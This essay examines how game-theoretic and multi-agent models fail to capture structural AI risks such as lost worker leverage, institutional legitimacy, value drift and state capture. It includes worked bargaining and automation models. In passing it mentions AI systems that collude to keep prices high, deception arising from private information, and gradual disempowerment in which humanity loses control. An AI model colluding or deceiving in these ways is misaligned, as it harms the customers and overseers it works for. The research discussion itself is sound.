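# Structural AI risks that multi-agent models describe poorly

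## What structural risk means and how multi-agent research describes it

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way society, its incentives and its institutions are arranged, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI). For example, fishermen who each take a modest catch can together empty a lake, though none of them wants to. Similarly, AI systems that work as intended, used by people who mean no harm, could still leave a society worse off once enough of them are in use. Four harms of this kind are workers losing bargaining leverage, institutions losing legitimacy, a population's culture and values drifting, and private interests capturing the state.

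AI safety researchers have mostly studied dangers other than structural risk, such as criminals with powerful AI tools or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want. When they write about structural risk, they tend to describe it as interaction among agents, meaning people, firms, states or AI programs that choose actions to pursue their goals. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interaction.

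### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the word "structure" into the discussion of AI risk. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these categories cover only the last step before the harm. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

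They use railways as a historical example. On one prominent account of how war began in 1914, Europe's interlocking train schedules forced each state to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example still illustrates structural risk because the trains ran exactly as their builders intended.

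They also compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set off the slide. The comparison implies that one can test whether a risk is structural by changing one agent's behaviour and seeing how far the risk falls. It falls a long way if it comes from a single saboteur, but stays roughly the same if it is structural, because another agent will eventually trigger the same harm.

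On this account, AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Better surveillance, for example, might let one state find another's hidden nuclear forces, which would tempt even a defensively minded government to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put labour displacement, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy in the same category. Existing structure can also make AI more dangerous, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

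*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone helped to write, favours treating "structural" as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a type of risk. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, but one can sensibly ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger. The post also defines structural factors as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors more likely to cause harm. This is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, which includes the environment as well as incentives. The difference matters because habits and loyalties are harder to write into a game than incentives are.

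A further dispute concerns blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), complained that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a rhetorical argument against using "structural", but he worried that without the term people conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. The Uber case suggests that both men have a point, because the pressure was real and particular engineers still disabled the brake.

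### Google DeepMind's two descriptions

Shah later led *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed statement of how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approaches safety. Dafoe is among its thirty authors. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the dangers into four areas: misuse; misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it; and structural risks. It describes structural risks twice, and the two descriptions differ slightly.

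The extended abstract defines structural risks as harms from "multi-agent dynamics" among people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented these harms. This definition is based on the avalanche test. Section 4.4 of the same paper instead describes harms that no human or AI intends. Their causes extend over long enough periods that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. These harms can come from the structure of society, complex interactions and individual human proclivities.

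If two armies' automated systems escalate a border incident into a battle within an hour, the case fits the extended abstract well but does not meet Section 4.4's condition that the harm develop over a long time. Section 4.4 does cover a man who lets an AI companion replace his friends over several years, since his own proclivities are part of the cause. Yet his case involves little multi-agent dynamics, and a change in one person's behaviour would end it. Shah and colleagues need the long time scale to separate structural risks from mistakes, which they limit to outputs so brief that the surrounding society stays roughly constant. The extra time helps only if someone notices the change and still has the power to reverse it.

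Most of the examples that Shah and colleagues give develop slowly. For individuals, they list artificial entertainment and companions that distract from genuine relationships, a weaker sense of achievement as machines do more of the work, and difficulty knowing what to trust. For society, AI systems may gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity has lost control, a hypothesis that other researchers call gradual disempowerment. Misinformation and inequality may strain democracy, surveillance may make dictatorships more stable, and reliance on one AI assistant for moral decisions may lock in a society's values. They end the list with the balance between attack and defence among states, and add that some of these examples may not count as severe harm at all.

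They then leave the whole category out of scope for practical reasons. Structural risks form a much bigger category than the other three, and each may need its own approach. A developer can do little alone, because solutions often require new norms or institutions, and what should count as a solution is partly political. They also consider misalignment easier to inspect, because it is a property of the model and an examiner can in principle find it by studying the model, while structural risk depends on the setting in which people deploy the model. They do expect alignment work to help somewhat, because if developers learn to align models to arbitrary targets, governments can regulate models against looser and more complicated specifications.

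The decision appears to stand. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which commits the company to act when a model reaches certain capabilities, sets thresholds for misuse and for misalignment together with automated AI research. It sets none for structural risk, which it mentions only as something that automated AI research might heighten. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overarching vision. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other partners are offering up to $10 million for technical research on the multi-agent part of the subject, through a call titled *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

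### A game between two developers

A multi-agent formalization describes a problem as a set of agents with specified options, information and goals, whose choices jointly produce the outcome. The most exact version is a game, which specifies the players, the actions each can take, what each knows, and the payoffs, which are how much each player values every possible outcome.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are each about to release a powerful AI system. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test its system for another six months or rush it to market. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

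| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 from testing and 4 from rushing, because rushing gets it to the customers first. If B rushes, A gets 1 from testing and 2 from rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same holds for B because the table is symmetric. Both rush, and each gets 2.

This result is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Let u_A(x, y) be A's payoff when A plays x and B plays y, and let u_B(x, y) be B's. The pair (x, y) is an equilibrium if u_A(x, y) ≥ u_A(a, y) for every action a open to A, and u_B(x, y) ≥ u_B(x, b) for every action b open to B. Of the four cells, only the one where both firms rush meets both conditions.

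The 2, 2 cell, where both firms rush, is also the only one that is not Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and both firms would gain by moving from 2, 2 to 3, 3. The two lopsided cells are efficient because any move away from 4, 1 leaves A worse off, and the same is true for B in the other cell. The set of all efficient outcomes is called the Pareto frontier.

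The game makes the avalanche comparison precise. If someone who always tests replaces the head of firm A, A's payoff drops to 1, B still rushes, and an under-tested system still reaches the public. A regulator can change the result by fining any firm that rushes an amount worth 2 units of payoff. Rushing then yields 2 against a rival that tests and 0 against a rival that rushes, while testing yields 3 and 1, so both firms test. The fine is like making the slope less steep, because it changes the outcome without requiring either firm to become more virtuous.

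The table also leaves out the public, who would suffer if an under-tested system failed, except to the extent that the firms care about them. It fixes the players, their options and their payoffs before anyone moves, so it is a poor fit for slow changes in power and values.

### The multi-agent taxonomy

The fullest survey of AI risk in these terms is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It covers only dangers that emerge, worsen or change in kind when there are several agents. It sorts failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree.

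Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 to drive, one on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two drivers can each follow a sensible rule and still block an emergency vehicle, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures will occur, because the models are old and the experimenters built in the clash.

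Conflict involves agents whose goals overlap but are not identical, as in nearly all real dealings. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in such a setting that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. This includes wars, lawsuits, overfished lakes and the cell where both developers rush, even if the developers bear each other no ill will. In one test they cite, 15 language models managed fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution, and even the most advanced models of 2024 kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. The definition covers waste but not distribution, so the cell worth 4 to one firm and 1 to the other is not conflict, because it lies on the frontier.

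Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us do not want, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. This can happen without developers intending it, since a program designed to make a profit may learn to collude if that raises profit.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Information asymmetries, where agents hold private information, can cause deception or make bargaining fail. Network effects mean that small changes in the links between agents can alter the behaviour of the whole group. Selection pressures from training or competition can favour agents with undesirable dispositions. Destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops, can arise when systems adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues count the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, as an example of both network effects and destabilising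 dynamics. Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents cannot make credible promises and so forgo gains that both sides want. Emergent agency may arise when harmless parts combine into a whole with new capabilities or goals. Multi-agent security is a concern because groups of agents open new routes for attackers.

Hammond and colleagues say that they draw on the study of complex systems and on security research as well as game theory, and several of their seven factors can be described without an equilibrium. They say they write mainly from a technical perspective because of their expertise and to keep the report manageable, and they acknowledge that this perspective is limited. Near the end, in a discussion of ethics, they consider who ends up with more power. They describe "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger or more numerous AI agents out-negotiate or exploit everyone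 else, possibly in ways that would be hard to catch through regulation.

By 2026 this vocabulary had reached policy work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that the European standards in preparation will probably miss all three failure modes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian framework, gives organisations a catalogue of risk factors, which it defines as properties of a system's design or operation that make failure likelier without being failures themselves. Both concern systems that somebody deploys and could in principle redesign. The taxonomy in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is broader. It separates breakdowns inside a multi-agent system from effects on the world around it, and uses the word "systemic" only for the latter.

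### Four slow risks

Bargaining leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by doing without you. If two hundred clerks who process an insurer's claims walk out, payments stop that morning, and the insurer takes this into account when it sets their wages. Once software can handle most claims, a walkout causes much less disruption. The next pay talks then go worse for the clerks, even if the firm never dismisses any of them, because the insurer's outside option, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached, has improved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name labour displacement as a structural mechanism, but workers can lose leverage without losing their jobs. Shah and colleagues mention the automation of work mainly for its possible effect on people's sense of achievement.

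An institution has legitimacy when people believe it has the right to decide and therefore comply even with decisions that go against them. A tenant who loses in court may think the judge was wrong and still move out. If a program decides the case and nobody at the court can explain the ruling, the tenant may refuse to leave, and the neighbours may take the tenant's side, even if the program makes mistakes less often than the judge did. Hammond and colleagues list institutions among the remedies for a lack of trust between agents, but that remedy works only while the parties accept the institution's authority.

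Cultural and value drift is gradual change in a population's beliefs, tastes and moral standards that nobody chose as a whole. For example, millions of people might ask the same few assistants how strictly to raise a child, or whether a lie to a friend was excusable. Each answer may be reasonable, yet twenty years later the common view of childhood or honesty could have changed without a vote or any identifiable argument. Shah and colleagues worry about a related danger, lock-in, in which values stop changing when they should continue to. Hammond and colleagues come closest to describing drift in an example with one user and two recommendation systems, one for news and one for social media. Each system adapts to the user's beliefs while also shaping them, so together they can entrench a view faster than either would alone.

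State capture means that private interests shape the making of laws and rules to their own advantage, and regulatory capture is the same thing at the level of one regulator. Suppose a parliamentary committee must write rules for AI in hospitals, but nobody on its staff understands the systems. The largest supplier lends it an expert, who drafts a definition that exempts the supplier's main product, and the committee adopts the draft. Everyone has acted lawfully, and perhaps sincerely. The case doesn't fully meet DeepMind's condition that nobody intends the harm, because the supplier wanted its exemption, but nobody planned a whole body of law that favours the firms it governs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that the biggest domestic obstacle to structural remedies tends to be regulators who lack resources and competence. Capture is a different obstacle, since a rich and expert regulator can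 also serve the wrong people. Of the three multi-agent failures, collusion looks the most similar, but Hammond and colleagues use that term for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, whereas the supplier and the committee are people who may deal with each other in a public hearing.

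## Conceptual arguments about what game models leave out

The claim that game theory misses structural risk could mean any of three things. One is that some of these harms cannot be written as games at all, in which case AI safety needs another kind of theory for them. Another is that the games could be written, but we would learn little from them beyond what we had assumed, in which case AI safety needs evidence about those assumptions. The third is that useful games are possible but researchers have not written them yet, in which case AI safety needs more of the work it already does.

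The claim that game models cannot represent these risks is hard to defend, because a modeller can add more players, actions and information. A game can have twenty rounds to cover a harm that takes twenty years, and its payoffs can depend on earlier rounds if people's tastes change. The best argument for the claim is that a model cannot include actions nobody has thought of yet. A modeller in 1990 could not have listed "ask an AI assistant" among a parent's options, but this problem limits every kind of forecast.

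If some game fits every possible history, finding one that fits is no evidence for it. A game is informative when its conclusion follows from assumptions that do not already contain it. The game between two developers is informative because it starts with firms that would both rather test carefully than have everyone rush, and shows why they rush anyway. If the modeller of value drift simply writes "from round ten, people care less about honesty", the game assumes the drift and does not explain it.

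A standard game has fixed players, options, rules and payoffs, and analysts usually look for failures in which everyone could have done better. Analysts who use such a game can miss a harm in five ways. The harmful outcome may be efficient, or the process being modeled may change people's preferences, who the players are and how much power they have, or the rules. The loss may also lie in a shared belief that no player chooses.

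### Losses that are efficient

Bargaining leverage shows how an efficient outcome can be a loss. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 units of income together. If their talks fail, the worker gets 20 elsewhere and the firm gets 30 by other means. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 20 − 30 = 50. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two such parties will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If w is the worker's income and f the firm's, they maximise

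(w − 20) × (f − 30), where w + f = 100.

If the worker gains x from the agreement, the firm gains 50 − x, and the product x(50 − x) is largest when x is 25. The parties divide the surplus equally, so the worker ends up with 45 and the firm with 55.

Now suppose the firm buys an AI system that could do most of the worker's job, which raises the firm's outside option from 30 to 70. The surplus shrinks to 10, and an equal split gives the worker 25 and the firm 75. The worker keeps the job and produces as much as before but earns 20 less.

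Both splits are efficient, since in each case one party can gain only at the other's expense. Nash's solution is always efficient, because efficiency is one of the conditions from which he derived it. The definition of conflict that Hammond and colleagues use therefore doesn't count this loss, just as it doesn't count the lopsided outcomes in the developers' game. A different measure, such as the smaller of the two incomes, would show the loss, because it falls from 45 to 25.

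The model also gives more than the size of the loss. With joint output Y and outside options d_w for the worker and d_f for the firm, the worker's income is

w = (Y + d_w − d_f) / 2.

The worker loses half of any rise in the firm's outside option but gains half of any rise in joint output. If the AI system raised output to 140, the worker would still earn 45. If instead other employers bought similar systems and the worker's outside option fell to 10, the worker would get 20 and the firm 80. Each firm's purchase would then weaken the bargaining position of workers at firms it never deals with, which makes the loss structural.

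So even a fairly simple game can usefully represent lost leverage. It computes the loss but takes the cause as given. The formula doesn't explain why the firm's outside option rose from 30 to 70, who paid for the software, or why no union or law prevented the change.

### Players who lose their place

One possible cause is the work itself. Suppose the software learns from workers' corrections to its output, and each year of corrections raises the firm's outside option by 10, while the worker's stays at 20. All the numbers here are invented.

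| Year | Firm's outside option | Surplus | Worker's income | Firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

After the fifth year the firm does better without the worker, who then stops being a party to any agreement. A game with a fixed list of players cannot describe how the worker drops out, but a longer game can if the modeller specifies how work improves the software.

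Workers may keep making corrections even if they see this coming. If the software learns from two hundred clerks, one clerk's refusal barely slows it and may cost that clerk a bonus. So each clerk helps, although all of them would be better off if all refused, and this is the same trap the two developers faced. The complaint that researchers have not built the right games therefore seems fair for bargaining leverage, because the parts of such a game are old and fit together easily.

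### Preferences that move

Cultural and value drift is a bigger problem for game models because analysts judge outcomes by the players' preferences, which drift changes. Suppose most parents in a town value letting children roam at 6 and supervising them closely at 4, so they let them roam. Over twenty years of advice from AI assistants, their values change to 3 for roaming and 5 for supervision, and they start supervising closely. The switch to supervision is a loss of 2 by the old values (from 6 to 4) but a gain of 2 by the new ones (from 3 to 5).

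An analyst who always used the original values would have to condemn changes that nearly everyone now welcomes, such as the spread of religious toleration. Using the final values would mean approving any manipulation that succeeded. Asking what the parents would want after careful reflection with good information is more attractive, but it requires a theory of good reflection, which has to come from outside the game. So a modeller can write down a game of drift and even predict its course, but the game won't show whether the drift is a harm, which is the main thing in dispute.

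### Rules that the players rewrite

In state capture, the players change the rules, so the result of one round becomes part of the rules of the next. When the supplier's expert drafts a definition that exempts the supplier's main product, the definition determines which firms must pay for safety tests next year. Those costs affect which firms can afford to lend experts to the committee when it next revises the law.

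A modeller can add an earlier game in which the players choose the rules. But that game needs rules as well, and some of them may come from previous lobbying, so at some point the modeller has to take the remaining rules as fixed. This is reasonable when the deeper rules change slowly. For example, a study of one bill can reasonably assume that the constitution will stay the same until the vote. The assumption becomes misleading when a few rounds of lawmaking can change who has a say in later ones, and that possibility is much of the reason to worry about capture.

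Capture can also be efficient for the players. The supplier gets its exemption, and the committee gets a finished draft it could not have written itself. The patients who bear the risk are not part of the negotiation, just as the public is not part of the developers' game.

### Beliefs that nobody chooses

An institution's legitimacy depends partly on what people think others believe about it. A judge can explain a ruling and a tenant can obey it, but neither has the option of making the court legitimate.

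Game theorists can describe such situations. If each resident expects the others to accept court rulings, accepting them is the best choice, because anyone who defies the court will stand alone. Defiance becomes the best choice when residents expect their neighbours to support a tenant who stays put. Both patterns are equilibria, so the model helps explain why authority can last for decades, collapse quickly and be hard to restore.

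A coordination game explains less about why expectations would change in the first place. It also treats a tenant who leaves because the court has the right to decide the same as one who leaves for fear of the bailiff, although the two would behave differently if the bailiff failed to come. The game is therefore informative about compliance, but much less so about the belief in the court's authority that makes compliance easy to secure.

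### GT-HarmBench as a test

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to turn AI risks into games, lets us check these arguments against actual research. It tests how language models behave in high-stakes dilemmas, using 1,535 scenarios. To build them, the researchers began with the 1,612 valid entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature, and asked GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, which entries involved real strategic interaction among several actors. It picked 604, or 37.5 per cent.

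That figure does not show that the other 62.5 per cent cannot be modelled as games, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to set aside technical faults, failures by a single actor, compliance restrictions and value judgements. The figure also depends on one model's classification, and that model was told to be generous about which games might fit. The average strategic risk matched three different games, which gives some support to the worry that fitting a game to a risk proves little.

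Every scenario uses one of six symmetric games, in which two players face the same two choices and the same payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the two developers' game. In Chicken, each player wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does. In Stag Hunt, the players do best by taking a risk together, but a player who takes it alone does badly. In Coordination, the players only need to match choices. In Battle of the Sexes, they also benefit from matching, but each prefers a different match. In No Conflict, one action is best for both players whatever the other does.

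GPT-5.1 wrote the stories and their payoffs and screened them for quality. Two members of the research team then read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs, and gave the same game label to 26. Cobben and colleagues presented the scenarios to 15 language models, all released by the end of 2025, and asked each model to advise both players separately. They counted a result as socially optimal if it gave the highest total payoff. The models reached that result in 61 per cent of scenarios overall. The averages by game were 47 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Battle of the Sexes, 57 in Stag Hunt, 77 in Chicken, 80 in Coordination and almost 100 in No Conflict. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 87 per cent overall, and the worst, Qwen3 30B, scored 33 per cent.

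The story around a game affected the results. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the rate of socially optimal results fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as payoffs alone, without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium, in which both players defect, about 91 per cent of the time. A payoff table can therefore describe the incentives correctly and still leave out something that changes behaviour.

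The restriction to symmetric games matters more for structural risk, because it leaves out the inequalities of power that someone studying capture or bargaining leverage needs to examine. Cobben and colleagues chose symmetric games partly because the set is small enough to study completely and partly to separate the dilemma itself from differences in power or information. They give the example of a regulator and a firm, which have unequal power but, they argue, face the same underlying problem of whether to cooperate.

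They acknowledge that their design omits many real situations, including repeated play, private information and groups of more than two, though they expect their findings to carry over to unequal versions of the same dilemmas. They argue that failure in the simplest setting is already informative. This is reasonable for a test of language models, but a catalogue of structural risks would need the omitted cases.

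An attempt to write each of the four risks as one of the six games shows what goes missing.

**Bargaining leverage.** The benchmark's "Unemployment" scenario is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two companies that run AI platforms. Each can phase in automation with employment guarantees or automate fully right away. If both automate fully, mass job losses lead to unrest and possible bans, which leave both companies worse off than if both had phased it in. The workers are not players, and their losses count only when they hurt the companies.

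If the unrest never came, both companies would prefer full automation, and the game would become Deadlock, a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is efficient. The companies would no longer face a dilemma, even though the workers would be no better off. Cobben and colleagues leave Deadlock out of their set of games.

**State capture.** Battle of the Sexes describes the supplier and the committee fairly well. Both would rather agree on a definition than have none, but the supplier wants a narrow one and the committee a broad one. Either agreement counts as socially optimal, so a committee that always gave way to the supplier would get a perfect score.

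**Cultural and value drift.** Two parents deciding whether to consult an AI assistant may be playing No Conflict, if each gets better advice by consulting it whatever the other does. The optimal result is that both consult it, but the payoffs don't include how their values change over twenty years. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two companies whose assistants compete by flattering users might explain where the pressure on those values comes from, but the people whose values change would no longer be players.

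**Legitimacy.** Stag Hunt describes this risk better. Two neighbours can each accept court rulings or rely on their own means. Both do best if both accept the court, and a neighbour who accepts it alone does worst. If both went from accepting the court to relying on their own means, the model would show a loss.

Even so, the benchmark takes trust in institutions as given. It tested five changes to the games, such as contracts and side payments. The most effective was a trusted mediator, which raised the rate of optimal results by 31 percentage points on average. In the basic version, the prompt described the mediator as respected and independent, and the mediator recommended an action from the best joint outcome. The experiment shows that models tend to follow a mediator with that reputation, but it did not test how a mediator gains or loses it.

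Social harms kept a similar share when the researchers turned risks into games: socioeconomic and environmental risks make up 20 per cent of the repository and 18.2 per cent of the benchmark. But in the seven sample scenarios printed in the appendix, the players are rival companies, states or professionals, never the voters, patients and workers put at risk. Games that included them as players would often be asymmetric, but economists have had such games for decades. This part of the gap therefore comes from the researchers' choices rather than from any limit of game theory.

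### Background conditions and shaped wants

Philosophers and sociologists criticised accounts of harm that rely on individual choices long before AI safety researchers took up the subject. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among many factories, which also gave work to people at home. Workers in such supply chains often received less than 6 per cent of the retail price. The small firms near the bottom were often close to insolvency, so an owner could plausibly say that the firm would lose its orders if it raised wages.

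Young defines structural injustice as a situation in which institutions and actions together put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundance. It arises when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules and together help cause a result that none of them directed or intended.

Some of this fits a standard game. Factories undercut one another, and poor countries compete for investment with low taxes and light regulation. Young notes the usual argument for labour laws, that a common minimum protects decent employers from less scrupulous rivals. Such a minimum works like the fine on the two developers.

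Young accepts that sweatshop workers may live better than they did in the countryside, as defenders of sweatshops point out. In bargaining terms, the worker earns more than her outside option and both sides gain from the deal. But unemployment is high where the factories open, and peasants nearby are losing their means of making an independent living, so every vacancy attracts many applicants. Young argues that people looking for someone to blame look for a departure from normal conditions, when the normal conditions may themselves be unacceptable. In Nash's example, she would ask why the worker's alternative is worth only 20, and why the firm's is now worth 70.

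Young also observes that people mostly keep such arrangements going out of habit, while focused on immediate goals. This is not a decisive objection to game models, because a modeller can treat habit as a strategy that nobody reconsiders. She also says that one usually cannot trace which person's actions caused which part of the outcome. That may be true, but it weakens her own account, because it makes it hard to say how much of a fall in workers' leverage came from AI and how much from trade or weaker unions.

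The sociologist Steven Lukes was more concerned with preferences. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three ways one party can have power over another: it can win an open dispute, keep the other's complaint off the agenda, or shape what the other wants so that no complaint arises.

Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago introduced controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962, although the company did little openly to oppose them. A game can explain much of Gary's delay. If local politicians expect the company to punish them for proposing controls, they stay quiet, and there is no dispute to observe. It is harder to use a game with fixed payoffs to describe a resident who has come to like the smoke because it means work. Her payoffs show no loss, so tests of efficiency or of how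 the worst-off person fares will not detect one.

Critics of Lukes ask how an outsider can know that someone who says she is content would want something else under different conditions. Lukes answered that we should consider what people would choose if they were free of whoever holds power over them, and that there is sometimes evidence of this, for example when control lapses for a time. Such evidence may be scarcer for drift caused by AI. If nearly everyone uses the same few assistants, there will be no unaffected group for comparison. There may also be no powerful party that wanted the change.

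### The individualist reply

Methodological individualists reply that talk of structures does not yet explain anything. The philosopher Jon Elster held that one can in principle explain every social phenomenon through individuals and their goals, beliefs and actions. Ylikoski's *Methodological Individualism* (2017) quotes this definition as capturing the spirit of the doctrine. In a 1989 passage reproduced in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), Elster treats individual action as the basic unit of social life.

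Methodological individualism can explain outcomes that nobody intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* recounts an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. One person walks through a wood by the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little. The next person finds that route slightly easier, and eventually a path forms that nobody planned. The path is a social pattern, but each step that created it makes sense from the walker's point of view. Hayek thought the same of prices. An early frost may reliably precede a change in the price of wheat, but we understand the link only when we know what growers and buyers do after a bad harvest.

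According to the same entry, interest in the doctrine revived in the 1980s largely because the Prisoner's Dilemma exposed the common mistake of assuming that a group with a shared interest will act on it. The economist Mancur Olson had already shown that members of a group may each leave the effort to others. His point applies to structural AI risk. Workers who would all lose from automation will resist it only if some of them have a reason of their own to do the work, and the same is true of AI companies that would all gain from capturing a legislature.

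The sociologist James Coleman developed a method for giving such reasons. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he broke the link between one social condition and another into three steps. The first condition affects individuals, the individuals act, and their actions combine to produce the second condition. A court might lose legitimacy this way if it adopted a program whose rulings litigants cannot understand. Some of the losing parties would then ignore the rulings, others would see that those people faced no consequences, and the court's authority would weaken. Researchers can measure something at each step. Coleman considered the third step the hardest, since the result is often more than the sum of individual actions.

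This is a good answer to anyone who blames "the system" without explaining further. It is a weaker defence of standard games, which take preferences as fixed, because individualism does not require that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes individualism from atomism, the view that people's psychology is complete before they enter society. Thomas Hobbes illustrated atomism by imagining men who spring from the earth like mushrooms, already mature. An individualist can accept that AI assistants change what people want, and Coleman's first step allows for this.

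In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster wrote about people who adjust their wants to what they can get. He used the idea against Lukes, and doubted that rulers can produce convenient wants in their subjects at will. People may resign themselves to their situation without any help, and rulers who benefit from this did not necessarily cause it. Similarly, an AI company may profit from a change in public taste that it did nothing to bring about.

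Lukes had also criticized methodological individualism. By 2006, according to *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, he distinguished several versions of it. His earlier objections did not cover the version that requires causal mechanisms at the level of individuals, which the handbook associates with Elster. One can therefore take Lukes's view of power seriously and still ask how, step by step, people's wants changed.

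Strict individualism would have drawbacks too, especially for the study of drift. According to the encyclopedia, the doctrine excludes or downgrades evolutionary explanations of culture and purely statistical generalisations. Yet a turn of phrase or a moral attitude might spread mainly because assistants repeat it often, even if nobody has much reason to adopt it. Even J.W.N. Watkins, who defended the doctrine in the 1950s, allowed for "half-way" explanations, such as a link between inflation and unemployment that leaves out the individuals behind it. He thought them unfinished but did not dismiss them as false or meaningless. A government could similarly make use of a reliable link between automation and wages before anyone had traced each step through the people involved.

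## Formal models that let power, preferences or rules change

For decades, economists and political scientists have built game-theoretic models in which power, values and institutions can change. These models are the strongest reply to the complaint that game theory misses structural risk. Five of them come close to describing the four slow risks. They cover firms that automate their own customers' jobs, poor people who threaten revolt, citizens who resist a ruler, parents who pass on their values, and industries that lobby. Only the automation model is about AI.

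What matters in each model is which changes come from the players' choices and which the modeller puts in by hand.

### Firms that lay off one another's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. The players in their model are N identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, and all of them choose at once. An automated task saves the firm s, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI. But the worker who loses the job then spends less. If workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and a displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, each automated task costs the industry

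ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in lost sales. The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss. It gains whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, while the industry gains only if s is greater than ℓ.

Suppose there are 20 firms, the wage is 40, and AI does the same task for 30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover a fifth of any wage they lose. Cutting a job then saves the firm 10 but costs the 20 firms a total of 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 in lost spending. The firm's share of that loss is 16/20 = 0.8, so it gains 9.2, while the industry as a whole loses a net 6. Each firm gains 9.2 from its own cut whatever the other 19 do, so every firm cuts. If each cuts one job, each ends up 6 worse off. A firm that alone kept the job would lose 15.2 from its rivals' cuts.

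The firms are in the same trap as the two developers, but here competition makes it worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 16, so it would keep its workers. An agreement among some of the firms would not help much. Twelve firms deciding jointly would bear 9.6 of the loss and still automate. Thirteen would bear 10.4 and keep their workers, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

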